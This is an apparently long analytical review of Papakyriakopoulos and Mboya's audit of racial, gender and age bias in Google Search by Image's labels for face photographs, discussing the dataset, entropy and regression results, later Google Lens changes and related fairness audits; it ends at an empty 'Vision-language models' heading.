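# Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya's audit of how Google's Search by Image labelled people

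## What Search by Image did and why it was studied

Search by Image was Google's reverse image search. A user gave it a picture instead of typed words, and it returned a short text label, similar images and links to related web pages. Google launched it in 2011 and replaced it with another product, Google Lens, in 2022. For *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) sent it 48,200 pictures of faces to study how its labels differed by the race, gender and age of the person shown.

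Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya were particularly provoked by the label "most black women in the world", which Search by Image returned for a photograph of an African woman in traditional dress. The label makes no sense as a description of a person. It reads more like a page title or search query with an adjective missing, and given what Google disclosed about the system, it could plausibly have come from text on the web.

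### How a picture became a label

Google explained the method in its 2011 launch post, *Search by text, voice, or image*. Software found the most distinctive points, lines and textures in the picture, built a mathematical model from them, and matched that model against billions of images in Google's index. It then used "page analysis" to help derive a "best guess" text description. Google did not say what page analysis involved, but presumably the software examined the pages on which matching images appeared and took the label from their text. If so, the system could label a picture without recognising a woman, a beach or a smile in it, provided it found a good match with text nearby.

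Google said that Search by Image worked best for pictures that already had related content on the web, so a famous landmark or painting would do better than a toddler's latest finger painting. A portrait of a private person is also likely to have little related content online. If no page shows that person, any words must come from pages about other people whose pictures look similar. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya saw both outcomes when they tested pictures of well-known technology executives. The system labelled photographs that Google had indexed with the executive's name. It generally failed to name the same people in unindexed stills from YouTube videos and gave them ordinary descriptive labels instead.

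In *Find smarter, more comprehensive Search by Image results* (2012), Google reported that it was changing the underlying algorithms almost every week. Search by Image now offered best guesses for more images, and its guesses were more specific. For example, a picture that might once have got "flower" now got "bird of paradise". Some guesses were still wrong, and some pictures got none. Google had also connected the product to its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, so a picture of a famous person could bring up a short biography. It had enlarged and updated the index too, so a news photograph could lead to the story within minutes of publication. A label therefore depended on both Google's code and what was on the web at the time, and the same picture could get a different label a month later.

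Google has published a more recent description of a "best guess label" for a different product, Cloud Vision, which software developers use to get structured information about pictures. Google Cloud's reference documentation defines the label as a guess at the topic of the image, "Inferred from similar images on the open web." The worked example in Google Cloud's *Detect Web entities and pages* is a carnival photograph labelled "rio carnival 2019 dancers". Two of the matching copies listed are in web folders dated July and November 2017, so the photograph can hardly show the 2019 carnival. The year very probably came from a page like another one in the list, a travel company's page with "Rio Carnival 2019" in its title. The mistake is harmless for a carnival, but the same method applied to a face would label a stranger with whatever people had written around pictures of someone similar.

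Search by Image and Cloud Vision, a related Google service, share the phrase "best guess", but this does not show that they ran on the same code. The exact method that Search by Image used at the time of the audit is not public, which is typical of Google's image products. In *From authority to similarity*, Pearce, Borie and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct the history of Google Images, the service that finds pictures for a typed query, from the wider computer vision literature. They found no image-search equivalent of the 1998 research paper in which Google's founders described their original text search.

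The gap matters because responsibility for a label depends on where it came from. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya describe an algorithm trained on a dataset, using labels chosen by its designers and owners. Google's own account suggests instead that the labels came from text on web pages. The two researchers also note that the labels may have been search queries that users had earlier associated with such pictures. If Google's staff drew up the vocabulary, an offensive label is fairly directly their choice. If software took phrases from pages or queries, Google's fault was instead publishing them without an adequate filter.

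### The authors and their questions

Orestis Papakyriakopoulos was then a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to Princeton's *CITP Seminar* announcement, he had a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in the philosophy of science and technology, both from the Technical University of Munich, and had been a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Civic Media in 2019–20. Arwa Michelle Mboya listed the Center for Civic Media as her affiliation.

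Papakyriakopoulos presented the work at the Princeton seminar on 23 February 2021. The announcement already mentions results from more than 40,000 faces, so most of the labels must date from before then. The preprint followed in May 2021, and *Social Science Computer Review* published the article online in February 2022 and in print in August 2023. The preprint's abstract says the algorithm produced "more diverse and positive descriptions of white men", while in the journal abstract Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2023) write only of "more positive descriptions". The journal abstract does not explain why they dropped "diverse", but one of the preprint's main numerical results concerns how varied each group's labels were.

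Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya argue that Search by Image was worth studying partly because few people had studied it. It was also part of the world's most popular search engine, and other parts of that engine already had a poor record. They cite Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book on how search engines reinforce racism, and a 2018 report in The Verge that Google had "fixed" a racist fault in its image labelling by removing gorillas from the technology.

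Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya set themselves three research questions:

1. How does the Search by Image algorithm "see" people of different races, genders and ages?
2. Which cultural and social structures does the algorithm reproduce?
3. What happens when people at the top of the technology industry become the objects of the algorithm?

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya use the word "see" deliberately, because they treat the algorithm as if it were a person raised in a particular society, an idea they take from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In practice, they answer every question using the text of the labels. Counting and statistics answer much of the question about race, gender and age, but the question about social structures requires interpreting what the counts mean. For the question about the industry, they collected pictures of 18 current or former executives and founders, including Google's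 chief executive and both of its founders.

### Audits and bias metrics

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya could not see inside the system, so they carried out an algorithm audit, in which researchers choose inputs, submit them and analyse what the system returns. The term "audit" comes from social science, where researchers have long sent matched applicants to employers or landlords to see whether race or sex affects how they are treated. In this audit, photographs took the place of applicants. This method can show that labels differ between groups and by how much, but it cannot by itself show which part of the system produced the difference, because the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs.

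Many audits produce a bias metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups, usually by the difference in error rates. If a program that guesses gender from photographs is wrong for 2% of one group and 10% of another, the metric is eight percentage points. The best-known study of this type is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which measured the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers. It was "intersectional", meaning that it looked at combinations of skin colour and gender, such as darker-skinned women, instead of each trait separately. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya cite it as evidence that commercial algorithms predict less accurately for some genders and races, and they use its approach for part of their own analysis.

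A metric of this sort needs a correct answer to compare with. For a gender classifier, that is the gender recorded in the dataset, which the researcher agrees to treat as correct. Search by Image returned free text. The two researchers could check a label containing "girl" or "gentleman" against the record, but no record could establish that "beautiful" or "happy" was correct. A system could get every gender right and still call the women in one group "hot" and the men in another "smart", and error rates would not show this. Comparing how often each group receives a given adjective can reveal some of these differences, but someone still has to decide which ones do harm and why. This is much of why the study's title refers to going beyond algorithmic bias.

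### Google Lens and the end of the best guess

Google had replaced Search by Image with Google Lens by the time the article appeared in print. Lens began as a tool for phone cameras, and Google moved it to the desktop in stages. PetaPixel's *How to Restore Reverse Image Search with Right-Click in Chrome* (2022), published that January, explained to photographers how to get the old function back after Lens replaced "Search Google for image" in the browser's menu. In April, 9to5Google (2022) reported that Lens had a new "Find image source" shortcut to the older results, probably added in response to annoyed users. Google then made Lens the default on the Google Images website too. Android Police reported that anyone who uploaded a picture there was now sent to Lens and needed an extra click to reach the older results.

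Search by Image compared whole pictures. Google says Lens compares the objects in a picture with other images, ranks the results by similarity and relevance, and may also use words and other data from the websites that host those images. Lens would therefore identify the breed of a dog in a photograph, but it may well identify a person's jacket.

Google has since added generated text to its image search results. On its current help page, Google lists the possible results as AI overviews, which are short machine-written summaries, search results for objects in the image, similar images, and websites that carry the image or one like it. The list does not include the one-line best guess. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Ask a Techspert*, interviewed a Google engineering director about the chat-like version, AI Mode. In AI Mode, Google's Gemini model analyses the picture together with the user's question,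 uses Lens to retrieve web results, and combines them into a written answer. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode*, reported in November that a Lens button in the image results now leads to an AI overview or to AI Mode, depending on where the user clicks it.

Hunter (2026), in *No Exact Matches Found*, tested the service for investigators from Australia in early September. Lens opened on a general tab, with separate tabs for AI Mode, exact matches and visual matches. For one photograph, it found no exact match and AI Mode confidently named the wrong place, while the Russian search engine Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites. Hunter complains more broadly that such tools now describe or identify a scene before they establish whether the picture appears elsewhere. If Hunter is right, description has grown from a single line of text in the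 product that Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya audited into the main function.

There is less evidence about how well Google identifies an unknown person from their face. Two commercial guides say it does this poorly. Social Searcher's *Visual OSINT 2026* (2026) says Lens "aggressively" blocks facial identity matches for privacy reasons. Social Catfish's *Best Reverse Image Search Tools in 2026* (2026) says Google can find where a photograph appears online, but recommends Yandex or PimEyes for matching faces. PimEyes is a website that scans a face and searches for other photographs of the same person; Michigan Public (2023) described it as popular with people who identify strangers for TikTok videos. Neither guide is a controlled test, and Social Catfish is itself in the people-search business, but their account fits Google's own list of results. A photograph that is already on a public page will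 probably lead to that page, and perhaps from there to a name. A photograph with no copy online will more likely bring up similar-looking pictures and matches for clothes or background, possibly with a generated description.

That description can still depend on what people have written around matching pictures. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gave four examples of an overview repeating a false claim that had circulated with a video clip. A Google spokesperson said the visual search results had paired a correct match with false text, which then fed into the overview. This is close to the 2011 design, with a language model's overview replacing the best guess.

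Full Fact also found that the overview changed between searches for the same query. So nobody can repeat the 2021 audit on the product it examined, and a new audit could not simply reuse its design. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya could collect one short label per picture and count how often each occurred, but an auditor of Google's visual search in 2026 would have to submit each face several times and find a way to compare whole paragraphs.

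## How the audit was run and how accurate and varied the labels were

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya took the faces for their audit from UTKFace, a public set of more than 20,000 photographs. AICIP, the University of Tennessee laboratory that released UTKFace, collected the pictures from the internet and recorded each person's age, gender and race in the file name. Age is a number from 0 to 116, gender is 0 for male or 1 for female, and race is a digit from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others", which covers groups such as Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. The file name for a 35-year-old Black woman would begin `35_1_1`.

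### From photograph to label

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya submitted each of 24,100 photographs in two forms: the original, which might show the person's whole body and surroundings, and a close-up of the face. This made 48,200 inputs. An automated browser uploaded each picture to the Google Images website and saved the label Google returned. In the paper's example of the procedure, the label is "famous african american women".

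The researchers then used Google's translation service to detect the language of each label. They used other software to pick out names and sort the words into nouns, adjectives and verbs. They also went through all the labels by hand, looking for frequent adjectives, stereotypes and anything unexpected. Finally, they compared the labels with the ages, genders and races in UTKFace.

The researchers used an anonymous browser, so Google had little personal information to tailor the results to, though it could still see a location. They deliberately used a German internet address to find out whether this would affect the labels. It probably did, because "frisur", German for hairstyle, was among the most common labels for Black people. However, they report no matching run from another country, so the size of the effect is unknown.

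Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya do not say when they collected the labels or how long it took. If the uploads took months, the labels may come from several versions of the system, which Google changed often.

A bigger complication is that UTKFace came from the web. Google may have indexed the page a photograph was taken from, so the label could describe that page rather than one about a stranger. Two of the labels in the preprint, "Happy african with laptop" and "old lady on beach", read much like stock-photo captions. A close-up is less likely to have an exact copy online, so comparing the two forms might have shown how much the labels depended on finding the original, but the preprint gives only combined results.

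### What the labels contained

Search by Image returned 17,944 different labels for the 48,200 pictures. According to the preprint, 13.6% of labels included a celebrity's name, such as Winona Ryder or Jackie Chan. Racial or ethnic terms appeared in 6.9%, ages in 4.3% and locations in 2.1%. Other adjectives, such as "beautiful" and "short", appeared in 15%, and verbs in 5.5%. Labels often combined several of these, as in "Italian actors over 50" or "indian sweet girl".

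The figures for gender are harder to interpret. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya report that 15% of labels indicated a person's gender, but also that nouns made up 45% and most of those were gender-specific. Most of 45% is more than 22%, so the two figures cannot be shares of the same total. One may count distinct labels and the other every answer or every word.

Search by Image also returned a term such as "trans" 28 times and a term for sexual orientation, such as "gay" or "lesbian", 44 times. The researchers conclude that people in the algorithm's "culture" were not exclusively heterosexual or limited to two genders. A simpler explanation is that these words appeared on pages with similar pictures. Either way, sexual orientation can't be judged from a face, and a wrong label could harm a private person.

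Between 70% and 90% of labels were in English, depending on the racial category. About 10% of the labels for people whom UTKFace records as Asian were in Chinese. Hindi accounted for 6% of labels for Indian people, and Spanish for 6% of labels for people in the "other" category. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya take this as evidence that the algorithm treated language as part of a person's culture. But if Google took labels from web pages, Chinese labels would appear whenever the best matches were on Chinese pages, even if the software never connected a face with a language. Either way, someone searching from Germany with a picture of an Asian German could get a label in Chinese.

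### Agreement on gender

When a label indicated a gender, the two researchers checked whether that gender matched the one recorded in UTKFace. It matched for 98% of White and Indian women and 97% of Black and Asian women. Among men, it matched for 98% of those categorized as White, 93% as Black, 92% as Indian and 88% as Asian. The preprint gives no figures for the "other" category.

Search by Image got men's gender wrong more often than women's, and the whole difference came from men who were not White. The commercial classifiers in *Gender Shades*, by contrast, were least accurate on darker-skinned women. One likely reason is the word "girl", which Search by Image typically used for women of all ages and often for Asian men too. A system that overuses a female word will label nearly all women correctly and make its mistakes on men. If equal numbers of Asian men and women had received gendered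 labels, the preprint's rates would mean that 11% of the female labels went to men and 3% of the male labels went to women.

Asian men were ten percentage points behind White men, and chance is not a good explanation for the gap. The preprint does not give the number of gendered labels in each group, but even if Asian men had only 200, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points.

Mistakes in UTKFace could explain part of it. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) found a few mislabelled images in UTKFace and corrected them by hand. If UTKFace wrongly recorded a man as a woman and Google labelled him correctly, the audit would count Google's label as an error. There is also some evidence that UTKFace's pictures of Asian men are unusual. In *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, Puc, Štruc and Grm tested two programs that guess age from a face.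 On UTKFace, the programs were wrong by an average of 11.6 years for Asian men and 8.6 years for Asian women. On a second dataset, the results for Asian men and women were similar. Puc and colleagues suspect that image quality, pose and lighting affect such results more than race does. Their study of age can't settle the question for gender, but it is a reason to repeat the gender test on other photographs before blaming Search by Image for the full ten points.

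Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya describe their accuracy and variety results together as signs of a "predilection for men and the White race". The accuracy results support the claim about race but not the claim about men, which depends on how varied the labels were.

### How varied the labels were

To measure variety, the two researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each combination of race and gender:

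H = −Σ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the share of a group's labels that are label xᵢ, and the sum runs over the distinct labels the group received. If every picture in a group got the label "girl", the entropy would be zero. Entropy rises as the group gets more distinct labels and as those labels become more equally common.

The preprint's entropies are below, next to the number of photographs in each racial category. The counts come from *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), which used a version of UTKFace with 24,086 images, almost the same number as the audit used. The count for "other" is the total minus the four named categories. It is close to the 1,692 in *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), which used a slightly smaller version of the dataset.

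| Category | Photographs | Entropy, men | Entropy, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,207 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Black | 4,555 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 4,027 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Asian | 3,585 | 4.9 | not given |
| Other | about 1,700 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

These numbers are the main support for the word "diverse" in the preprint's abstract, which the journal's abstract leaves out.

The size of the gap depends on the base of the logarithm used to calculate entropy, which Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya do not state. It cannot be 10, because 17,944 labels could then produce an entropy of at most 4.25. Base 2 is hard to reconcile with so many different labels. The most likely choice is therefore the natural logarithm, the default in most statistical software. With that base, a group that received 365 labels equally often would have an entropy of 5.9, and a group that received about 110 labels equally often would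 have an entropy of 4.7. White men's labels would then be more than three times as varied as those of women in the "other" category.

But much of that difference could come from the number of photographs. Entropy tends to be underestimated when it is calculated from a sample, especially a small one, because rare labels are less likely to appear. If each category divides evenly between men and women, there were about 10,200 photographs of White men and 1,700 of "other" women. A label that Google gives to one picture in 5,000 would appear about twice among the White men but probably not at all among the "other" women.

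A rough calculation shows how much group size can affect entropy. If 30% of the pictures in each group got a label that no other picture in the group received, those labels would add 0.3 × log N to the entropy of a group of N pictures. This is 2.77 for 10,200 pictures and 2.23 for 1,700. Even if the remaining labels were equally varied in both groups, the entropies would differ by 0.54, nearly half of the reported gap of 1.2. The 30% is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the 48,200 inputs received 17,944 different labels.

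The table fits this explanation well. White people have the most photographs and the highest entropies, followed by Black people and then Indian people. The exception is Asian men, who have a slightly lower entropy than "other" men even though there are about twice as many photographs of Asian people as of people in the "other" category. Sample size probably cannot explain that, so Asian men's labels may really have been less varied.

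Sample size also probably doesn't explain the gap between White men and White women. UTKFace has 12,566 men and 11,520 women overall, and if the split is similar among White people, sample size would have an effect far smaller than the reported difference of 0.3. This gap is the preprint's best evidence that men received more varied labels. The comparison by race is less clear, because Black men's labels had the same entropy as White women's with perhaps half as many pictures. With equal samples, Black men's labels might well have been more varied.

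A group's labels can also be more varied without describing people more richly. Every celebrity's name is a separate label, so a group with many recognisable actors and politicians will have high entropy even if everyone else in it gets "gentleman". The preprint does not break down celebrity names by race or gender. Translations also raise entropy, because "frisur" and "hairstyle" count as separate labels even though they mean the same thing.

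The researchers could have dealt with most of this by repeatedly drawing the same number of pictures from each group, removing the names, and averaging the entropies, but they report no such test. They could also have used a more balanced dataset, such as *FairFace* (2019), which the preprint cites. It had 108,501 images and was designed to be balanced across seven racial groups.

### Who decides a person's race and gender

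According to AICIP, a program called DEX estimated the age, gender and race of everyone in UTKFace, and a human annotator then checked the estimates. The developers of DEX, which stands for "deep expectation", presented it as a way to estimate apparent age from a single picture. AICIP does not explain how DEX estimated race. The audit's gender test therefore compares Google's software with another program's estimates, checked by one person.

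Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge that the UTKFace records are approximate. They add that race is a social construct, so the categories reflect the views of the people who built the system, not those of the people in the pictures. They also object that recording only two genders erases non-binary people. They used the records anyway because they considered the results important. They also note that their language software made mistakes and did not cover every language in the labels.

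Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya urge other researchers to build datasets that treat identity as constructed and fluid instead of as rigid categories. Where that is impossible, they say researchers should describe the practical and ethical limits in detail, especially if the people in the pictures never described themselves.

Papakyriakopoulos later helped to build a dataset that meets part of this request. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with 24 others, introduced Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They could choose more than one ancestry, and could write their own answer if the options did not fit. Participants gave most details separately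 for each image, so a person's pronouns can differ between images, but their ancestry stays fixed. This is more flexible than a single digit in a file name, although an auditor who wants to compare groups must still sort people into categories.

FHIBE would also help show how a system labels someone with no pictures online, a question UTKFace leaves open. Xiang and colleagues used Google Cloud's web detection to look for copies of the submitted photographs, and removed people whose pictures turned up. The check was imperfect because the tool returned few results for images of people, and some of its matches were for clothing or a landmark. Still, FHIBE should contain far fewer photographs that appear with a caption on another website than UTKFace does, though this will become less true if copies of FHIBE spread online.

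The additional details can also help explain errors. When Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns. UTKFace has no labels for hair, so the audit could not check whether long hair was the reason Search by Image labelled Asian men as girls. Another model, BLIP-2, had an error rate about five times as high for people with she/her pronouns as for those with he/him pronouns. Search by Image showed the reverse pattern, so an auditor cannot assume which gender a system will misread.

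FHIBE includes only adults, so an audit using it could not test how a system labels children. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, note that it over-represents younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and that nobody can verify the ages or pronouns participants reported. Small samples also remain a problem, because combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, far too few for a useful estimate of entropy.

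The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, most of which it rejected, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, excluding staff time.

UTKFace is free for non-commercial research, and researchers still use it. *FairLens* (2026), a test of how fairly AI models answer questions about people in pictures, uses its faces and its records of their age, gender and race. *FairLens* avoids one problem with the Search by Image labels, because "Cannot tell" is the correct answer to some of its questions, those about a role or character trait that a face cannot reveal.

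## Which words were given to which groups

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya found that Search by Image typically labelled women of every age "girl" and commonly labelled men of every race "gentleman" or "man". It often labelled White women "blond" and gave Black people hair terms such as "afro", "buzz cut" and "frisur". Black men often got "player", while Asian and White men got "businessperson". No occupation appeared among the most frequent labels for women.

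Some of these differences come from the photographs. Labels for babies and children were most common for Indian, Asian and "other" people, and "senior citizen" was most common for White people, but the two researchers attribute this to the ages of the people in UTKFace. They also attribute "sitting", a frequent label for Asian women, to the photographs. That explanation could also apply to "player" and "businessperson", which they treat as stereotypes. If many of the Black men in UTKFace are professional athletes, "player" is often correct. To show a stereotype, the researchers would have had to compare Black and White men who were not athletes. The explanation does not apply to "girl", which is the wrong word for a 60-year-old whoever else is in the dataset.

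In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran a much more controlled test, on Google Cloud Vision. They submitted official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job and wear business clothes. The software still labelled women "girl" and men "gentleman". Women got about three times as many labels for physical traits as men (5.3 against 1.8 per portrait), and men got about one and a half times as many for occupations. More than half of the women got "hairstyle" but hardly any men did, although women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. Most of the labels were correct, but the software was biased in which correct labels it chose. These results are good evidence for the gender pattern in Search by Image. Schwemmer and colleagues found no substantial effect of ethnicity, but they compared only White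 with non-White politicians and counted broad types of label, so they could have missed a word that was common for one group.

The two products also share some vocabulary, including "girl", "gentleman" and "businessperson". These words, like "close-up" and "selfie", look more like the categories of a trained image classifier than like page titles or search queries. Schwemmer and colleagues write that Cloud Vision shares its underlying technology with Google's image search. By the time of the audit, Search by Image may therefore have taken its short generic labels from a fixed vocabulary and longer ones, such as "black men hair twist", from web text or queries. If so, Google was more directly responsible for the label "girl" than for "most black women in the world".

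Labels with superlatives, such as "best african beautiful girls" and "hottest hong kong women", look like web text. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya write, without giving counts, that such labels were very common but never included the White race. However, their word cloud of superlative labels contains "white", "russian" and "britains", although a single word in a cloud could describe something other than a person, such as a dress or a dog.

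White women may have received superlatives even if no superlative named White people. People who write about attractive White women often don't mention race, so the label might be "hottest women". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, cites research on whiteness as an "unmarked norm", a default that goes unmentioned while other identities get named. The absence of "White" from the superlative labels fits that idea well. Finding out whether non-White women received more superlatives would require a count for each group.

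### How the regression works

For a more systematic comparison, the researchers fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a model that estimates how age, gender and race change the odds of each possible label. They write that they chose 39 adjectives, though their tables list 41 different words. Every other label, from "girl" to a celebrity's name, went into one baseline category. For each adjective, the model is:

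log(P(adjective) / P(baseline)) = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·female + β₃·Black + β₄·Asian + β₅·Indian + β₆·other

Age is in years. Each of the other variables is 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if not. White men are the reference group, so all of these are 0 for them. Each trait multiplies the odds by e raised to the power of its coefficient.

For "beautiful", the preprint's appendix gives an intercept of −7.51, −0.01 for each year of age, +2.72 for women and +1.69 for Black people. At age 40, this works out as follows:

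| Person aged 40 | Sum | Odds against baseline | Baseline labels for each "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | −7.91 | 0.0004 | about 2,700 |
| Black man | −6.22 | 0.002 | about 500 |
| White woman | −5.19 | 0.006 | about 180 |
| Black woman | −3.50 | 0.03 | about 33 |

A Black woman's odds of being given the word were about 80 times a White man's, but it was rare even for Black women. The appendix rounds the age coefficient to two decimal places, which could change each of these odds by about a fifth.

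### Which adjectives differed

The next table shows how much each trait multiplied the odds of some of the main words. It includes only effects that the appendix marks as statistically significant. A dagger marks effects that were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

| Word | Women, compared with men | Racial groups, compared with White people | Each ten years of age |
|---|---|---|---|
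| beautiful | 15 | Black 5.4, Indian 2.4 | 0.9 |
| handsome | 0.02 | Black 2.5 | – |
| hot | 1.5 | Indian 2.2, Asian 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ugly | – | Black 8.8, other 13 | – |
| smart | 0.2† | – | 0.6 |
| good | 0.5 | Asian 0.2† | – |
| bad | – | Black 2.7†, Indian 3.1† | – |
| rich | – | Asian 0.4†, Indian 0.3 | 1.3 |
| poor | 1.8† | Indian 15 | – |
| human | 0.2 | Black 2.9, Indian 1.6, Asian 1.5 | 1.2 |

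Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya conclude that the algorithm linked character words more with men and generally described White people more positively. The results for "smart", "good", "bad", "rich" and "poor" mostly fit this conclusion, although "rich" was no less likely for Black people. Contrary to the general pattern by race, the algorithm was more likely to apply "handsome" and "beautiful" to Black people than to White people. Its use of "happy" did not differ significantly by race.

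Age had some of the clearest effects on the labels. Search by Image was less likely to label older people "cute", "pretty" or "sweet", and more likely to label them "rich", "classy" or "happy". The researchers think the algorithm idealised young people's looks and associated older people with status and wellbeing. A simpler explanation for "rich" is that older people tend to have more money.

One of the character results probably comes from misreading a German word. The researchers write that Black people were less associated with kindness, based on the label "kind". "Kind" is also the German word for child, and the audit used a German internet address. In the model, a one-year-old White boy is about 100 times as likely to get this label as a 40-year-old White man, a pattern much like that of "cute". People don't describe babies as kind that much more often than adults, so the result very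 probably shows who was labelled a small child and has nothing to do with character.

### Problems with the regression

The appendix does not mark the effect of being Black on "kind" as significant anyway, although the preprint's summary table lists it. The two tables disagree on three other words as well:

- **sad:** the summary lists Black and Asian people as likelier to get the label. In the appendix, the significant effects are for Black and Indian people.
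- **good:** the summary lists Asian and Indian people as less likely to get it. Only the Asian effect is significant in the appendix.
- **slim:** the summary lists Black people as likelier to get it, but the appendix shows no significant effect.

The preprint's text follows the summary table on "sad", "kind" and "good". For "sad", someone probably copied the wrong row. The appendix also seems to contain an error, because it marks a coefficient of 0.04 for Asian people and "normal" as significant. That would mean a 4% difference was detectable in a word that almost nobody received.

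Many of the words were so rare that a few labels could determine the result. The appendix's coefficients and the number of photographs in each racial category imply that "ugly" appeared about twice for White people, six or seven times for Black people and three or four times for "other" people, out of 48,200 inputs. A dozen such labels are worth reporting because they are offensive, but they are weak evidence of how the system usually treated anyone, and two or three web pages could have produced most of them.

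Rarity also explains why some very large coefficients are not significant. The coefficient for Black people and "tribal" is 6.22, which multiplies the odds by about 500, but the estimated number of these labels is almost zero for White people and only around ten for Black people. The coefficient for Black people and "smart" is −4.17, which probably means that no Black person got the label. Standard significance tests work badly when a group has no cases, so the non-significant result for "smart" is not good evidence that Black and White people were equally likely to get it.

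The researchers tested 41 words against six predictors, which gives 246 coefficients besides the intercepts. Chance alone would make about 12 of these significant at the 5% level. They mark 63 as significant in the appendix, and 49 of those pass the 1% threshold, so most of the stronger results are unlikely to be flukes. The other 14, which include the effects on "bad" for Black and Indian people and on "smart" for women, are weaker evidence because chance would produce eight to ten results in that range. The researchers mention no correction in the preprint for counting each photograph twice, as an original and as a close-up. If the two versions often got similar labels, the results look more certain than they are.

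The model has no term for race and gender combined, so it assumes that being Black multiplies the odds of "beautiful" by the same amount for women and men. The figure for Black women in the worked example depends partly on that assumption. The claim that the algorithm sexualised non-White women is therefore based on the researchers' reading of the labels. They write that pictures labelled "hot" showed mostly non-White women, but about 58% of the people in UTKFace are not White, so this would probably be true even if every group got the label equally often. In the regression, Indian people were more likely than White people to be labelled "hot", Black people were about as likely, and Asian people were half as likely, despite the label about Hong Kong.

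### What "beautiful" and "human" mean

The result for "beautiful" is much firmer because, by the model's estimates, Black women alone received well over a hundred such labels. Celebrity names could explain a little of the gap, since White people had fewer chances to receive any adjective if Google recognised more White celebrities. But even if names made up 25% of White people's labels and only 5% of Black people's, the resulting ratio would be about 1.3, far below 5.4.

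It is less clear that the use of "beautiful" for Black people is bad for them. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya call it exoticising, arguing that Search by Image repeatedly labelled non-White people by their looks, favourably or not. They connect this with research on how Western societies sexualise non-White women. Another possibility is that the word came from websites where Black women write about beauty and hair for each other. That would also fit the use of "natural", a common term for Black hair that has not been straightened, which was about 16 times as likely for Black people as for White people. The researchers could have tested their reading by counting how often "beautiful" appeared with a racial term, since "beautiful african girls" marks a woman as a type, unlike "beautiful smile".

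Earlier auditors made a similar judgement after finding the opposite result. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) tested six commercial image taggers on 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Clarifai used words such as "attractive" and "pretty" less often for Black people than for others, which the researchers called disturbing. Imagga used such words most for Asian people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) also treat lower attractiveness as the harm. They audited 27 image generators and found that faces generated for groups associated with darker skin tended to score as less attractive.

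Both concerns can be reasonable, since a system can demean people by calling them ugly or by treating them as exotic. But if more praise and less praise both count as discrimination, the direction of the difference can't show whether a system discriminates. An auditor should say beforehand which pattern would count as fair. A service that labels strangers' faces probably shouldn't rate anyone's looks.

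The researchers argue that Search by Image treated White people, especially men, as human by default, and gave non-White men the least informative label available, "human". The regression supports part of this, since a Black man was nearly three times as likely as a White man of the same age to be labelled "human". But it also implies that a White man was about five times as likely to get the label as a White woman, and nearly twice as likely as a Black woman. If the label reduces people, it reduced White men more often than most women. The software may have returned "human" when it found nothing more specific, which may have happened more often with Black men. That would still be worse service for them, but it would not imply that only White people are human by default.

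In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues used the same six taggers and 597 portraits, and treated a missing "person" or "human" tag as a denial of humanity. Google's tagger left out both words for 492 of the portraits. By their counts, it did so for 94% of women and 70% of men, but for almost the same share of Black people (81%) as White people (82%). The other taggers made few such omissions. Clarifai, Imagga and IBM's Watson made 21 in total, eight of them for Black women. Like Search by Image, Google's tagger used these words more for men, but it did not show the same difference between Black and White people.

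The older audits' findings are most consistent on gender. Kyriakou and colleagues found that Clarifai and Imagga described women's looks more than men's, and that Clarifai gave the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Gender accounted for 44% of the variation in Clarifai's comments on attractiveness, and race for 7%. Everyone pictured wore the same shirt and had a neutral pose, so differences in clothing or setting cannot explain these results.

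### Vision-language models

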